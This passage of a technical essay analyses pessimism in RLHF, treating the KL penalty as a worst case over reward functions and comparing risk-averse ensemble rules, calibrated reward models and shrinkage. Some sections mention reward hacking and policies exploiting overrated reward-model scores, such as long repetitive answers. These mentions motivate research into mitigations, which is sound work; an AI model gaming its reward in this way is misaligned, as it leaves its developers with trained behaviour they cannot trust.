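E_π[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = min over Δ in D of E_π[r − Δ],

where D contains every Δ that satisfies

E_π_ref[exp(Δ/β)] ≤ 1.

The proof uses convex duality. A convex function curves upward like a bowl, so at each point it equals the highest of the flat surfaces that lie on or below it. The KL penalty is a convex function of the policy, and a flat surface here has the form E_π[Δ] minus a constant. We can therefore write the penalty as a maximum over Δ:

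β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = max over Δ of { E_π[Δ] − β · (E_π_ref[exp(Δ/β)] − 1) }.

To check this, maximize the right-hand side one response at a time. The part that depends on Δ(y) is π(y)Δ(y) − β π_ref(y) exp(Δ(y)/β). Its derivative is zero when π(y) = π_ref(y) exp(Δ(y)/β), which gives

Δ*(y) = β log(π(y) / π_ref(y)).

The average of Δ* under the policy is, by definition, β times the KL divergence. The average of exp(Δ*/β) under the reference policy is the sum of π_ref(y) · π(y)/π_ref(y). This equals the sum of the policy's probabilities, which is 1. The term in round brackets is then zero, and the right-hand side equals the penalty.

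It remains to replace the subtracted term with a limit on Δ. For any Δ in D, the term in round brackets is zero or negative, so E_π[Δ] is no larger than the whole expression in curly brackets, which is no larger than the penalty. Δ* belongs to D and reaches the penalty exactly. The most the adversary can subtract on average is therefore β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), which proves the claim. (If the policy never gives some response, Δ* is minus infinity there, and the adversary can approach the minimum but not reach it.)

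Training with a KL penalty thus searches for the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward over the set of functions r − Δ. This is maxmin expected utility over reward functions because D is the same for every policy. If each policy could have its own set, any way of scoring policies would count as a worst-case rule, because we could give each policy a set containing only a reward function that assigns that policy's score to every response.

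The condition on D also prevents the adversary from lowering the reference policy's expected reward. Because the exponential function curves upward, the average markdown under that policy can't be above zero, so its worst case is its ordinary expected reward under the learned reward. The reference policy therefore has much the same role as the certain option in the argument from Gilboa and colleagues' Caution condition, since other policies have to be shown to be better than it.

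The adversary has a separate limit for each prompt, and within a prompt it can lower one response's score only by raising others. In robust MDP terms, the set is s-rectangular, so the KL penalty preserves the value of hedging between responses to the same prompt, which the worst-member rule loses. The penalty also avoids that rule's problem with zero points, because adding 10 to every score for a prompt raises every policy's worst case by 10 and leaves the order of the policies unchanged.

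### A case with two responses

Suppose response G has a learned reward of 1 and response H has 0. The reference policy gives each half the time, and β = 1. The best policy under the penalty gives G with probability 0.731 and H with probability 0.269.

The adversary's worst changes against this policy lower G's reward by log(0.731/0.5) = 0.380 and raise H's by 0.620. G's reward falls from 1 to 0.620 and H's rises from 0 to 0.620, so the policy receives a reward of 0.620 whichever response it gives. The penalized value is also 0.620, which is the policy's expected learned reward of 0.731 minus the KL divergence of 0.111.

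| Policy | Expected learned reward | KL penalty | Worst-case expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always G | 1 | 0.693 | 0.307 |
| G with probability 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.111 | 0.620 |
| Reference policy | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

Always giving G earns the most under the learned reward but has a lower worst case than leaving the model untrained. The adversary can lower G's reward by almost log 2 (0.693) and satisfy the condition on D by raising the reward of H, which this policy never gives. A policy that sometimes gives H would receive part of any such increase.

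The two altered rewards are equal because the worst markdown against the best policy, π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, is r(y) − β log Z, which leaves every response with the same reward, β log Z. No policy has a better worst case, because every policy earns 0.620 when both responses are worth 0.620, and the trained policy guarantees that much. Ortega and Lee (2014) noted in *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* that this indifference is a standard feature of a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player gains by changing only their own.

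### How far a reward can fall

The protection has a limit, which follows from the condition on D in one line. The average of exp(Δ/β) under the reference policy is a sum of positive terms, so no single term can exceed 1. For any response y, this means π_ref(y) exp(Δ(y)/β) ≤ 1, or

Δ(y) ≤ β log(1 / π_ref(y)).

If β = 0.1 and the reference policy gives a response with probability one in a million, the adversary can lower that response's score by at most 1.38 points, so any larger overestimate lies outside the set. Suppose the reward model correctly scores all ordinary responses 0 but overrates this one, which is also worth 0. If it scores this response 1, the trained policy gives it about 2% of the time. With a score of 1.38, the share is about half, and with a score of 2 it is 99.8%.

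The same limit explains the earlier example, in which the reference policy gave response B 1% of the time and B scored one point higher than A. With β = 1, the worst case can lower B's score by at most 4.6 points, and B's share stayed below 3%. With β = 0.1, it can lower B's score by at most 0.46 points, less than half of B's lead, and the policy came to give B most of the time.

The worst-case guarantee doesn't cover errors this large. The policy earns at least its penalized value under every reward function in the set, so the guarantee holds for the true reward only if the true reward is in the set. Brekelmans and colleagues derive a matching bound, which shows that the best penalized value is at least the top score minus the markdown limit for the response with that score. If the reward model gives the one-in-a-million response 10 points, training will find a policy with a penalized value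 of at least 8.6, even if the response is worthless.

The adversary can mark down a single long response by a large amount, because any particular long response from a language model is extremely improbable. But a flaw in a reward model often affects a whole kind of response, such as flattering ones. If the reference policy produces that kind with total probability p, the adversary can't mark all of them down by more than β log(1/p), since their terms together can't exceed 1. This limit shrinks as p grows, so the penalty protects least against common flaws. With β = 0.1, it gives at most 0.46 points of protection against a flaw that affects one response in a hundred, however long and varied those responses are.

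Choosing β means choosing the size of the set D, much as Ellsberg's bettor does by choosing ρ. A larger β gives a larger set. As β grows without limit, D expands to include every Δ whose average under the reference policy is at most zero, and the best policy approaches the reference policy. As β shrinks to zero, D allows only markups, and the rule reduces to maximizing the learned reward. Whether a given β is large enough depends on how often the reward model makes very large errors.

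### What the 2022 paper corrected

Statisticians have long known that adding a penalty can be equivalent to preparing for a worst case, but this connection is newer in reinforcement learning. *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (2023) identifies only four works that make the connection in that field, including one by Brekelmans and colleagues.

Ortega and Lee had derived the one-step game with a different restriction on the adversary. Their adversary could subtract any amounts from the rewards, but incurred a penalty that grew exponentially with those amounts. Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, extended the result to sequences of decisions and to any concave objective. They also proved that the trained policy is an ordinary optimum for the worst-case reward function. This is only weakly reassuring, because other policies can be optimal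 for that function too. In the example with G and H, the worst-case rewards are equal, so every policy is optimal for them.

Neither paper described a set of reward functions, and without one it is hard to say which errors the policy is safe against. Brekelmans and colleagues supplied the set by turning the penalty on the adversary into the fixed limit that defines D. They also extended Ortega and Lee's indifference result to sequences, where the adversary's change to an action's reward equals the action's advantage, which is its long-run value minus the value of the agent's current state.

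*Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2021) studies a close relative of the KL penalty, a bonus of β times the policy's entropy, which is higher the more evenly the policy spreads its probability. One experiment shows why spreading helps. Eysenbach and Levine trained policies to push a puck to a goal, then put an obstacle in the way. The policy trained with the bonus had learned many routes and often got around the obstacle, while the policy trained without it used one route and almost always hit it.

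Eysenbach and Levine's theory had odd consequences, though. With no reference policy in the formula, the adversary must keep the unweighted sum of exp(Δ/β) over all responses at or below 1. If there are two or more responses, every Δ must then be negative, so the adversary can only raise rewards. The set of allowed rewards therefore excludes the learned reward itself, where Δ = 0 everywhere. A larger β also makes the set smaller, so they concluded that a stronger entropy bonus makes a policy less robust, which surprised them too.

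Brekelmans and colleagues traced all of this to an additive constant. For n responses, the entropy bonus equals β log n minus the KL penalty toward a uniform reference policy. The constant β log n doesn't change which policy is best, but it shifts every reward function in the set. In the example with G and H, using the entropy bonus leaves the trained policy unchanged, but the "worst-case" reward is now 1.313 for both responses, higher than any reward the model assigned. Subtracting the constant, which is log 2 ≈ 0.693 here, brings it back to 0.620. The learned reward is then in the set again, and the set grows with β as it should.

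*Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* (Derman, Geist and Mannor, 2021) gives an explicit set for the KL penalty, but the set changes with the policy. For β = 1, it contains every reward function that gives each response at least r(y) − log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). For the trained policy in the example, it contains every reward function that scores both G and H at 0.620 or more. This set gives the right minimum but leaves out the learned reward, which scores H at 0. D contains this whole set and the learned reward. D also does not change with the policy, so only the later result puts the KL penalty in the maxmin form that economists use.

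To illustrate the result, Brekelmans and colleagues trained agents on a small grid where picking up a pill earned 5 points and stepping in water lost 1. They used a uniform reference policy and plotted the worst-case reward changes for three penalty weights. In the square beside the goal, the adversary lowered the reward for moving to the goal and raised the rewards for moving toward the water. Heavier penalties protected the agent against larger changes but reduced its penalized value. With the lightest penalty, the agent barely departed from a fixed route. The rewards in this experiment were correct, so it doesn't show whether a real reward model's errors would fall inside the set.

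### KL on the policy and KL on beliefs

Economists also have a worst-case rule that uses the KL divergence, called multiplier preferences. It is easy to confuse with the KL penalty because the formulas are mirror images. The KL penalty, weighted by β, applies to how far the agent moves its own choices from the reference policy. In multiplier preferences, the divergence is weighted by θ and measures how far an imagined adversary moves the probabilities from the agent's best guess.

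Suppose that two reward models score a single response at 1 and 0, and the best guess gives each model a probability of one half. With θ = 1, the adversary does the most damage by raising the probability of the lower score to 0.731. Including the penalty for this change, the response is then worth 0.380, less than its mean of 0.5. The example with G and H used the same numbers, but there the agent shifted probability toward the higher score and ended with 0.620, more than the reference policy's 0.5. Ortega and Lee point out that one formula covers both cases. As its parameter runs from one extreme to the other, its value goes from the maximum of the rewards through their mean to their minimum. The KL penalty lies on the maximum side of the mean, and multiplier preferences lie on the minimum side.

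The two penalties also have opposite effects. A high β makes the agent more cautious by keeping its policy close to the reference policy, whereas a high θ keeps the adversary close to the best guess, so the agent acts almost as if it had no aversion to ambiguity. We can't infer θ from a large β alone, because a developer could use both penalties in the same system, for example by training with a KL penalty on a reward that already accounts, through the adversary, for uncertainty about which reward model is right.

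### Does the set describe doubt about the reward?

The obvious objection to reading the KL penalty as ambiguity aversion is that D doesn't depend on evidence about the reward. It is defined using only β and the reference policy, so it stays the same however many comparisons people made, whichever responses they compared, and however much they disagreed.

The example with G and H shows how far D can be from any set that the evidence supports. G's 1-point lead means that 73% of people prefer it, while the worst-case reward function scores the two responses equally, which would mean 50%. A true share of 50% would be quite plausible after ten comparisons and ruled out after 10,000, but D contains that function in both cases.

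The penalty also fails the equivalent of Ellsberg's test. Suppose two responses have the same learned reward and the same probability under the reference policy, but thousands of people have judged one and nobody has judged anything like the other. An ambiguity-averse agent would favor the judged response. A policy trained with a KL penalty gives both the same probability, because its formula depends only on the learned reward and the reference probability.

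The worst-case form is also weak evidence of a motive, because Husain and colleagues' theorem produces an adversary from any concave objective, whatever its purpose. Eysenbach and Levine prove a kind of converse. For any collection of reward functions, they take the policy with the best worst case and define a new reward as the logarithm of its probabilities. Training on that reward with an entropy bonus then recovers the same policy. Ortega and Lee explain the penalty without assuming any doubt about the reward. Their agent starts from a prior policy and tries to maximize expected utility, but it runs out of resources for working out what to do, so it ends up between the prior policy and the optimal one. The same objective also arises from Bayesian inference, which involves no aversion to uncertainty.

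A defender of the ambiguity reading can reply that the reference policy does carry information about the evidence, since the responses that people compare usually come from it. A response with a probability of one in a million would probably not appear in 100,000 comparisons, while one with a probability of one in a hundred would appear about 2,000 times. The adversary's largest markdown, β log(1/π_ref(y)), is greater for the rarer response. So D allows more doubt about responses that people have judged less often, without anyone having to measure that doubt directly. Brekelmans and colleagues similarly suggest that an agent may turn uncertainty about its reward estimate into a penalty on its policy, and they give learning from human preferences as an application.

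This is a reasonable defense of the penalty, but the reference policy is a crude guide to how much evidence there is for a response's score. If each response's score had to be estimated separately from people's judgments, the statistical error would grow roughly in proportion to 1/√π_ref(y). Lowering the probability from one in a hundred to one in a million would multiply the error by 100, but it only triples the markdown limit. Reward models also generalize, so an unusual wording of a well-tested answer may have a reliable score despite its low probability. Xu and colleagues' experiment fits this: their pessimistic reward model let a policy move very far from the reference policy without any loss of quality.

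More data should also reduce ambiguity, as a sample from the urn does for Ellsberg's bettor, but D doesn't shrink as comparisons accumulate unless a developer lowers β. Developers who set β by checking trained policies against fresh human judgments are in effect adjusting it to how far they can trust the reward model, so for them the comparison with ρ is fair. But this applies the same level of trust to every response, and nothing in the trained system represents the developers' doubt.

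Derman and colleagues' work suggests that we can better connect the penalty with evidence by starting from the plausible set and deriving the penalty from it. They observe that the size of such a set typically reflects confidence in an estimate. If the set is a ball of fixed radius around the learned rewards, the matching penalty is the radius times the length of the vector of the policy's probabilities. Zhu and colleagues' confidence sets similarly give a penalty that depends on which responses people compared. Such penalties can also greatly reduce computation. On a five-by-five grid, Derman and colleagues needed 54.8 seconds to evaluate a policy by searching for the worst case directly, and 0.02 seconds with the equivalent penalty.

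Both of these penalties differ from the KL penalty. A developer who started from doubts about particular scores and derived the matching worst-case rule would usually get a different formula, one that treats a well-tested response and an untested one differently even when the reference policy produces them equally often. The KL penalty has the exact mathematical form of ambiguity aversion, but it reflects ambiguity about the reward only to the extent that the reference policy's probabilities happen to indicate where human judgments are sparse.

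## The case for risk aversion: charging for the spread of possible rewards

The KL penalty does not account for how uncertain a response's score is. The risk-averse view represents that uncertainty with a probability distribution over each response's reward. An agent that trusts this distribution but dislikes spread will value an uncertain response below its mean reward. On this view, pessimism needs no new decision theory, because expected utility theory already allows for a dislike of spread.

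The agent needs a reason to dislike spread in reward, because if every point of reward were worth the same, it should maximize the mean. Bradley-Terry scores don't work this way, since they reflect how often people prefer one response to another, not how much they would lose by getting the worse one. The same difference in score could separate two harmless jokes, or a safe dose of a drug from a dangerous one. A developer can therefore reasonably hold that a fall from 0 to −3 does more harm than a rise from 0 to 3 does good, which amounts to a concave utility function over scores.

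### Variance, tails and exponential utility

Suppose eight members of a ten-member reward ensemble score a response at 1 and the other two score it at −1. If the agent gives each member equal probability, the mean reward is 0.6. Three common methods reduce this value to account for the spread.

One way to penalize the spread of possible rewards is to subtract a multiple of the variance from the mean, as the variance-penalty rule does. The variance here is 0.64, so subtracting half of it from the mean of 0.6 leaves 0.28. This penalizes surprisingly high scores as much as surprisingly low ones.

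Another option is to use only the low end of the distribution. A lower quantile, called value at risk in finance, is the reward that a given share of the distribution falls below. In the example, the 10% quantile is −1 and the 25% quantile is 1. The 25% quantile would still be 1 if the two low scores fell to −100, because a quantile ignores how bad the outcomes below it are. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) avoids this problem by averaging the whole worst tail. The worst half of the ensemble has two scores of −1 and three of 1, so the 50% CVaR is 0.2.

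The last is the entropic measure:

−θ log E[exp(−r/θ)].

This measure is the sure reward that an agent with utility −exp(−r/θ) finds as good as the uncertain one. A smaller θ means stronger aversion to spread. The response's value is 0.18 at θ = 1 and −0.84 at θ = 0.1.

The claim that risk aversion needs no new decision theory is strictly true only of the entropic measure, which is an expected-utility rule for every distribution. Variance penalties, quantiles and CVaR can all violate the independence axiom, even when the probabilities are known.

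### One formula behind the ensemble rules

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* arrives at the entropic measure by a different route, through multiplier preferences. If p is the agent's distribution over the reward of one response and Q is the distribution that the adversary puts in its place, the response is worth

min over Q of { E_Q[r] + θ · KL(Q ‖ p) }.

The worst distribution is Q*(r) = p(r) exp(−r/θ) / C, where C is the average of exp(−r/θ) under p. Then log(Q*/p) = −r/θ − log C, so the adversary's penalty, θ · KL(Q* ‖ p), equals −E_Q*[r] − θ log C. Adding the expected reward E_Q*[r] cancels the first term and leaves −θ log C, which is the entropic measure. In the example with θ = 1, the adversary raises the probability of the low score from 20% to 65%, and the response is again worth 0.18. Because the same value can be interpreted as either risk aversion or caution about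 an adversary, the two attitudes are hard to tell apart from behavior.

Three familiar ensemble rules follow from this formula. As θ grows, changing the probabilities becomes too expensive for the adversary, and the value approaches the ensemble mean. As θ shrinks to zero, the adversary puts all the probability on the lowest score, which gives the worst-member rule. For values in between, the paper expands the formula as a series:

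μ − σ²/(2θ) + κ₃/(6θ²) − …

Here μ is the mean, σ² is the variance, and κ₃ measures asymmetry, with negative values when the long tail is on the low side. If p is a bell curve, every term after the variance is zero, so the variance-penalty rule is exact. Its multiplier is 1/(2θ), which developers would otherwise have to tune.

The example is far from a bell curve, so the variance-penalty rule is only an approximation there:

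| θ | Entropic measure | Variance-penalty rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| 0.1 | −0.84 | −2.6 |

(The paper estimates the variance by dividing by nine instead of ten, which would lower the last two values of the variance rule to about 0.24 and −2.96.)

At θ = 1 the variance rule isn't cautious enough, because it doesn't account for the long tail on the low side. At θ = 0.1 it is far too cautious and values the response at −2.6, which is lower than any member's score. If all ten members score a second response at −2, the rule values that response at −2 and prefers it to the first, even though every member scores the first one higher.

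The variance rule can go this low because it matches an adversary who may use negative probabilities. This adversary incurs a penalty of θ/2 times the average of (Q/p − 1)². At θ = 0.1, the adversary's best choice gives the score of 1 a "probability" of −2.4 and the score of −1 a "probability" of 3.4. *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (Jin, Hu and Paschalidis, 2026) proves a related result for a standard-deviation penalty applied to training losses, not to uncertain rewards. That penalty equals a genuine worst case as long as none of the implied weights is negative.

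*A Unifying Lens* still recommends the variance formula as the default for small ensembles, because the shape of a distribution is hard to estimate from a few scores. With five members, even the estimated variance has a typical error of about 71%. The paper also sets θ equal to the KL weight β for simplicity, though it notes that they need not be equal. This makes some sense, because a developer who loosens the KL penalty then gets more pessimism about the reward. But a KL weight of 0.1 also means θ = 0.1, the value at which the variance rule did so badly in the example.

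### The branch where uncertainty raises the reward

The same paper shows that Bayesian reasoning can also lead to the opposite attitude. Imagine that each response either succeeds or fails, and that it succeeds with probability exp(r/β), after shifting all rewards so that the highest possible one is zero. Take the reference policy as the prior over responses, and use Bayes' rule to find how likely each response is, given success. The result is proportional to

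π_ref(y | x) · E_p[exp(r/β)].

This matches the optimal policy under a KL penalty if each response's reward is β log E_p[exp(r/β)]. Because the exponential curves upward, this value is never below the mean reward. In the example, it is 0.81 at β = 1 and 0.98 at β = 0.1, compared with a mean of 0.6.

The two low scores have little effect here because the agent's objective depends only on the chance of success. A 20% chance of a bad reward can reduce that chance by at most a fifth, however bad the reward is. When p is symmetric, the optimistic and pessimistic values lie equally far above and below the mean.

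So a distribution over rewards doesn't by itself make an agent cautious. According to the paper, the optimistic value is the Bayesian-optimal way to use an uncertain reward model under this success model, if robustness is not a concern. Caution has to come from an additional preference, such as concave utility, or from a reason to think the estimates are too high.

### Disagreement among people

People's disagreement about a response is the clearest case of risk. *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (Dorka, 2024) trains a reward model to predict this disagreement. The model estimates 19 quantiles, from 5% to 95%, for each of 19 attributes such as helpfulness and harmlessness. To fit the 5% quantile, training penalizes an overestimate 19 times as heavily as an equally large underestimate, so about 5% of ratings fall below the prediction. A second network weights the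 attributes according to the prompt and uses those weights to combine the quantiles.

The combined distribution probably overstates the spread, because adding up the 5% quantiles assumes that a response that does unusually badly on one attribute does so on all of them. The model's mean score still works well, reaching 91.2 on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, compared with 90.8 for a similar model that predicts a single number per attribute.

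Dorka then trained two policies with the same reward model. One maximized the mean reward, and the other maximized the expected value of −exp(−λr), which ranks single responses exactly as the entropic measure does with θ = 1/λ. The risk-averse policy ended with higher values for the quantiles from 5% to 25% and about the same mean reward, which supports the case for risk aversion. But Dorka measured these rewards with the same model used to train the policies, so the result doesn't show that people would have disliked fewer of the responses.

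This method also measures little of the uncertainty that comes from ignorance, because Dorka deliberately models only the uncertainty that more data can't remove. For a response unlike anything people rated, the predicted quantiles could be close together but all wrong.

Some recent methods apply CVaR to another kind of spread, the variation among the outputs that a policy samples. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a form of RLHF that maximizes the average reward of the worst fraction of responses. *Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees* (2026) combines the mean with CVaR for diffusion models, which generate images and other data by gradually removing noise. These methods can reduce the number of outputs to which the reward model gives low scores. They don't address overrated outputs, because their high scores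 keep them out of the worst tail.

### A distribution over reward functions

Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, apply CVaR to ignorance about the reward itself. Their agent watches demonstrations and forms a posterior distribution over the reward functions that could explain them. It then chooses the policy π that maximizes

λ · E[ρ(π, R)] + (1 − λ) · CVaR[ρ(π, R)],

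where R is a reward function drawn from the posterior and ρ(π, R) is the policy's expected return under R. At λ = 1 the agent is an ordinary Bayesian, and at λ = 0 it considers only the worst tail of reward functions. Because CVaR here applies to whole policies, it preserves the hedging that the worst-member rule loses. Brown and colleagues solve the problem with linear programming and don't need rectangular sets.

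One of their experiments models a factory deciding when to replace machine parts. Replacement has a fairly predictable cost. Doing nothing is cheaper on average, but its cost has a long tail that grows as the machine ages through four stages. They drew 2,000 possible cost functions and defined the tail as the worst 1%. The policy with λ = 1 never replaced the parts. The policy with λ = 0 sometimes replaced them in the second and third stages and always in the fourth. Intermediate values of λ greatly improved results in the tail for a small loss in the mean.

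In another experiment, an agent could infer from a single path across a grid that red cells were worse than white ones, but not by how much. Even the policy with λ = 0 took a shortcut through a red cell, because white cells might also be bad, which made a long detour risky too. This kind of risk aversion differs from the KL penalty because it can favor unfamiliar behavior when familiar behavior might also be bad.

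*Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends the method to tasks with continuous states and actions. The main difficulty is obtaining the posterior. Brown and colleagues note that the standard method must repeatedly solve a full decision problem, which is hard for complex tasks.

Researchers working on language models usually estimate the spread with an ensemble instead. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings and found that their scores for a single response varied widely. They multiplied the KL penalty on each response by the variance of its scores. The more the scores for a response vary, the larger the penalty for giving it more often than the reference policy does.

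The test used 80 policies trained with the variance-weighted penalty and 80 trained with the ordinary one, all starting from the small language model GPT-2. A larger reward model stood in for the true reward. The estimated chance that a policy would do worse than the starting model was 29% with the ordinary penalty and 5% with the weighted one, while the average true reward was statistically the same. This is fairly strong evidence that disagreement within the ensemble carried useful information, at least for a model this small.

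Their tests on larger models are less informative because the errors were centered on zero and the spread was correct by construction. A language model gave an interval of possible scores for each response, training used random draws from that interval, and the midpoint counted as the true reward. Even so, the benefit varied widely. The chance of doing worse than the untrained model fell from 36% to 7% in the best case but only from 48% to 41% in the worst.

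### One penalty for noise and ignorance

In *One Risk to Rule Them All*, Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022) argue that a single risk measure can cover both randomness in the environment and the agent's ignorance of it. They study offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded experience. Their method trains several models of the environment and samples possible next states from all of them. It then uses the risk measure to make low-value states more likely, and trains the policy on the result. An action is therefore rated lower if its outcomes are noisy or if the models predict different effects for it.

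A simple case shows how the two combine. Suppose the value of the next state follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ_A within each model, and the models' means follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ_E. The average of the worst tenth of outcomes is then

mean − 1.755 · √(σ_A² + σ_E²).

In this formula, noise and ignorance are interchangeable. An action with σ_A = 3 and σ_E = 4 has the same value as one with σ_A = 5 and no disagreement. Ellsberg's typical bettor would prefer the second, but Rigter and colleagues' agent is indifferent between them, so their method clearly treats ignorance as ordinary risk.

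In a currency-trading task with a random exchange rate, the method averaged 64.0 over its worst tenth of runs, compared with 31.4 for a version without risk aversion. Its average over all runs was lower, at 78.8 against 99.7. A version with only one model of the environment still averaged 61.3 over its worst tenth, so most of the benefit came from avoiding noise.

The simulated robot environments have no randomness, and the goal was the highest average return, so there was no real spread of rewards for the agent to avoid. Yet without the risk-averse step, training diverged on several tasks and did worse on others. Risk aversion evidently helped by steering the policy away from states where the learned models were wrong. This supports using the method, but it suggests that the penalty was useful because it corrected for model errors, not because safe outcomes were preferable in themselves.

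*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) applies the same idea to rewards, reducing an action's reward when ensemble members disagree about it or when human ratings vary a lot. The paper reports 93.6% fewer incidents of reward hacking in small grid worlds, though these have far fewer possible behaviors than a language model does.

### Where the distribution is least reliable

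The main objection to the risk-averse view is that every penalty described here depends on the reported spread, which can be much smaller than the actual error. Suppose the error in a score has a standard deviation of 2, but the reported value is 0.5. With θ = 1, the variance penalty should be 2 points but is only 0.125. Training favors such cases, because a policy that maximizes the mean minus a penalty will drift toward responses whose mean is too high and whose reported spread is too low.

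*A Unifying Lens* acknowledges that its formula depends on an accurate distribution of possible rewards. A single Bradley-Terry score provides no distribution, so developers need an ensemble or a Bayesian version of the reward model's last layer. The reported uncertainty must also be calibrated, meaning that it matches the actual errors. Ordinary training data make this harder, because a preference that 51% of people share and one that 99% share can end up as the same label. The paper suggests using labels that preserve people's degree of confidence and training with a loss that rewards accurate probabilities. It also suggests CVaR for distributions with very long tails, because the entropic measure is unstable for them.

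*RewardUQ* (2026) tested four common ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty and found that none was consistently best. Larger models gave diminishing returns, which the paper attributes to overconfidence. One of the four methods, a Bayesian last layer, measures uncertainty with a formula of the same form as the penalty in Zhu and colleagues' confidence sets, so the risk-averse and worst-case approaches can lead to nearly the same calculation. In both, a strange response gets a large penalty only if the network represents it differently from familiar ones. The paper tested all four methods on a standard benchmark without training policies against them, so even good results wouldn't show how the methods handle responses from a policy that has learned to exploit the reward model.

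In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to guarantee calibration. Their reward model predicts quantiles, as Dorka's does, and they adjust the width of its intervals on a separate set of rated responses until the intervals contain, say, 90% of the ratings. During policy training, a response with a wide interval has less influence. In their example, a prompt asks for a brief tip, and the reward model gives 8 points to a good answer and 20 to a long, repetitive one. The average for the group of sampled answers is 9, so standard training discourages the good answer and strongly encourages the bad one. Their method would give the score of 20 almost no weight.

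But the guarantee holds only if new responses come from the same distribution as the ones used to set the intervals, and training a policy changes that distribution. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that a severe shift may make the intervals unreliable. They mainly tested predictions on held-out data, where their method did better than the alternatives on all three datasets, and they leave broader tests in reinforcement learning to future work. Their weighting also differs from risk aversion because it shrinks both low and high scores toward the group average, so a low-scoring response is discouraged less when its score is uncertain.

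*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) states that when a system samples several responses and keeps the best, the penalty should be small for typical responses and large for atypical ones, so that the reduced score stays below the true reward. A penalty based on spread meets this requirement only if the spread grows as responses become less typical. If all ten members of an ensemble give a worthless response 9 points, then the mean, the variance rule, CVaR and the entropic measure all value it at 9, whatever θ is. Experiments on ensembles can measure how often this happens.

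The worst-member rule also gives this response 9 points, so a defender of risk aversion can fairly reply that treating the ensemble as a plausible set doesn't help. But someone who doubts the distribution can add reward functions that no member represents. The set behind the KL penalty does this crudely for rare responses, even those on which every reward model agrees. A risk-averse agent can only increase its aversion to the reported spread, which has no effect when that spread is zero. To fix this while keeping the risk-averse view, developers have to improve the distribution itself. Pan and colleagues propose updating the calibration during training, but that would take expensive new ratings of the responses the policy has begun to write.

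## The case for neither: expected value with the overestimate corrected

If developers had an accurate distribution over possible rewards, they might not need to build in any aversion to spread. A third view of pessimism is that when a strange response gets a very high score, the score is probably too high. An agent that corrects for this lowers the score to what such a response is worth on average, then maximizes expected reward as usual. It has no aversion to spread or to unknown odds, and seems pessimistic only to someone who assumes the original scores are accurate.

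### The optimizer's curse

A search for the highest score tends to pick an overrated response, as the example with 1,000 equally good responses showed. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) prove this for any choice of the option with the highest estimate, even if the estimates are unbiased, meaning that the errors average zero for options of any given true value. It happens even with three options. In their simplest example, which Ben-Haim (2019) reproduces in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, three options are all worth 0 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1. The chosen option falls short of its estimate by 0.85 on average, or by 1.54 if there are ten options.

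Ben-Haim gives a short proof. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's, and its true value is no higher. So the chosen option's overestimate is at least as large as the best option's. Because the estimates are unbiased, the best option's overestimate averages zero, so the chosen option's must average zero or more.

The bias shrinks slowly as the options' true values move apart. If the three true values are −1, 0 and 1, she picks the best option 73% of the time and her average disappointment is 0.54. The original paper gave 0.22 because of a simulation error, which Smith and Winkler corrected in 2007.

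The curse doesn't necessarily lead to bad choices. A 2026 blog post, also titled *The optimizer's curse*, stresses that the problem is overestimating what the choice will yield. If every estimate is equally noisy and she has no other information about the options, the highest one is still the best pick. The correction can change the choice when some estimates are noisier than others. This is usual for a reward model, because people have compared many ordinary responses and few strange ones.

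### Shrinking scores toward the average

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, using Bayes' rule. Suppose that true reward follows a bell curve across responses, with mean 0 and variance τ². A score V equals the true reward plus an independent, bell-shaped error with mean 0 and variance s². The expected true reward, given the score, is then

V · τ² / (τ² + s²).

The fraction is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between responses. The formula pulls noisier scores further toward the average, which is why statisticians call this shrinkage.

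Let τ² = 1. A familiar response scores 3 with an error variance of 0.25, so its expected true reward is 3/1.25 = 2.4. A novel response scores 4 with an error variance of 3, so its expected true reward is 4/4 = 1. An agent with no aversion to risk or ambiguity therefore picks the familiar response, and would pick the novel one only if it scored more than 9.6.

If the prior and the error variances are right, the agent needs no further correction for having searched through many responses. An unbiased score is right on average among responses with the same true reward, which the agent doesn't know, while a shrunken score is right on average among responses with the same original score, which it does know. Because the agent's choice depends only on the scores, picking the highest shrunken score introduces no new bias, whether it searched three responses or three million.

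Shrinkage also differs from the penalties that risk-averse agents use. The variance-penalty rule would need a multiplier of 2.4 for the familiar response and 1 for the novel one to reproduce the two corrected values, so no single multiplier works. Shrinkage also raises low scores. If the two responses had scored −3 and −4, their expected true rewards would be −2.4 and −1, and the agent would pick the novel one. Pan and colleagues' method pulls uncertain scores toward the group average from both sides, which makes it closer to this view than to risk aversion. The view would also explain why Rigter and colleagues' risk penalty improved average returns in environments with no randomness.

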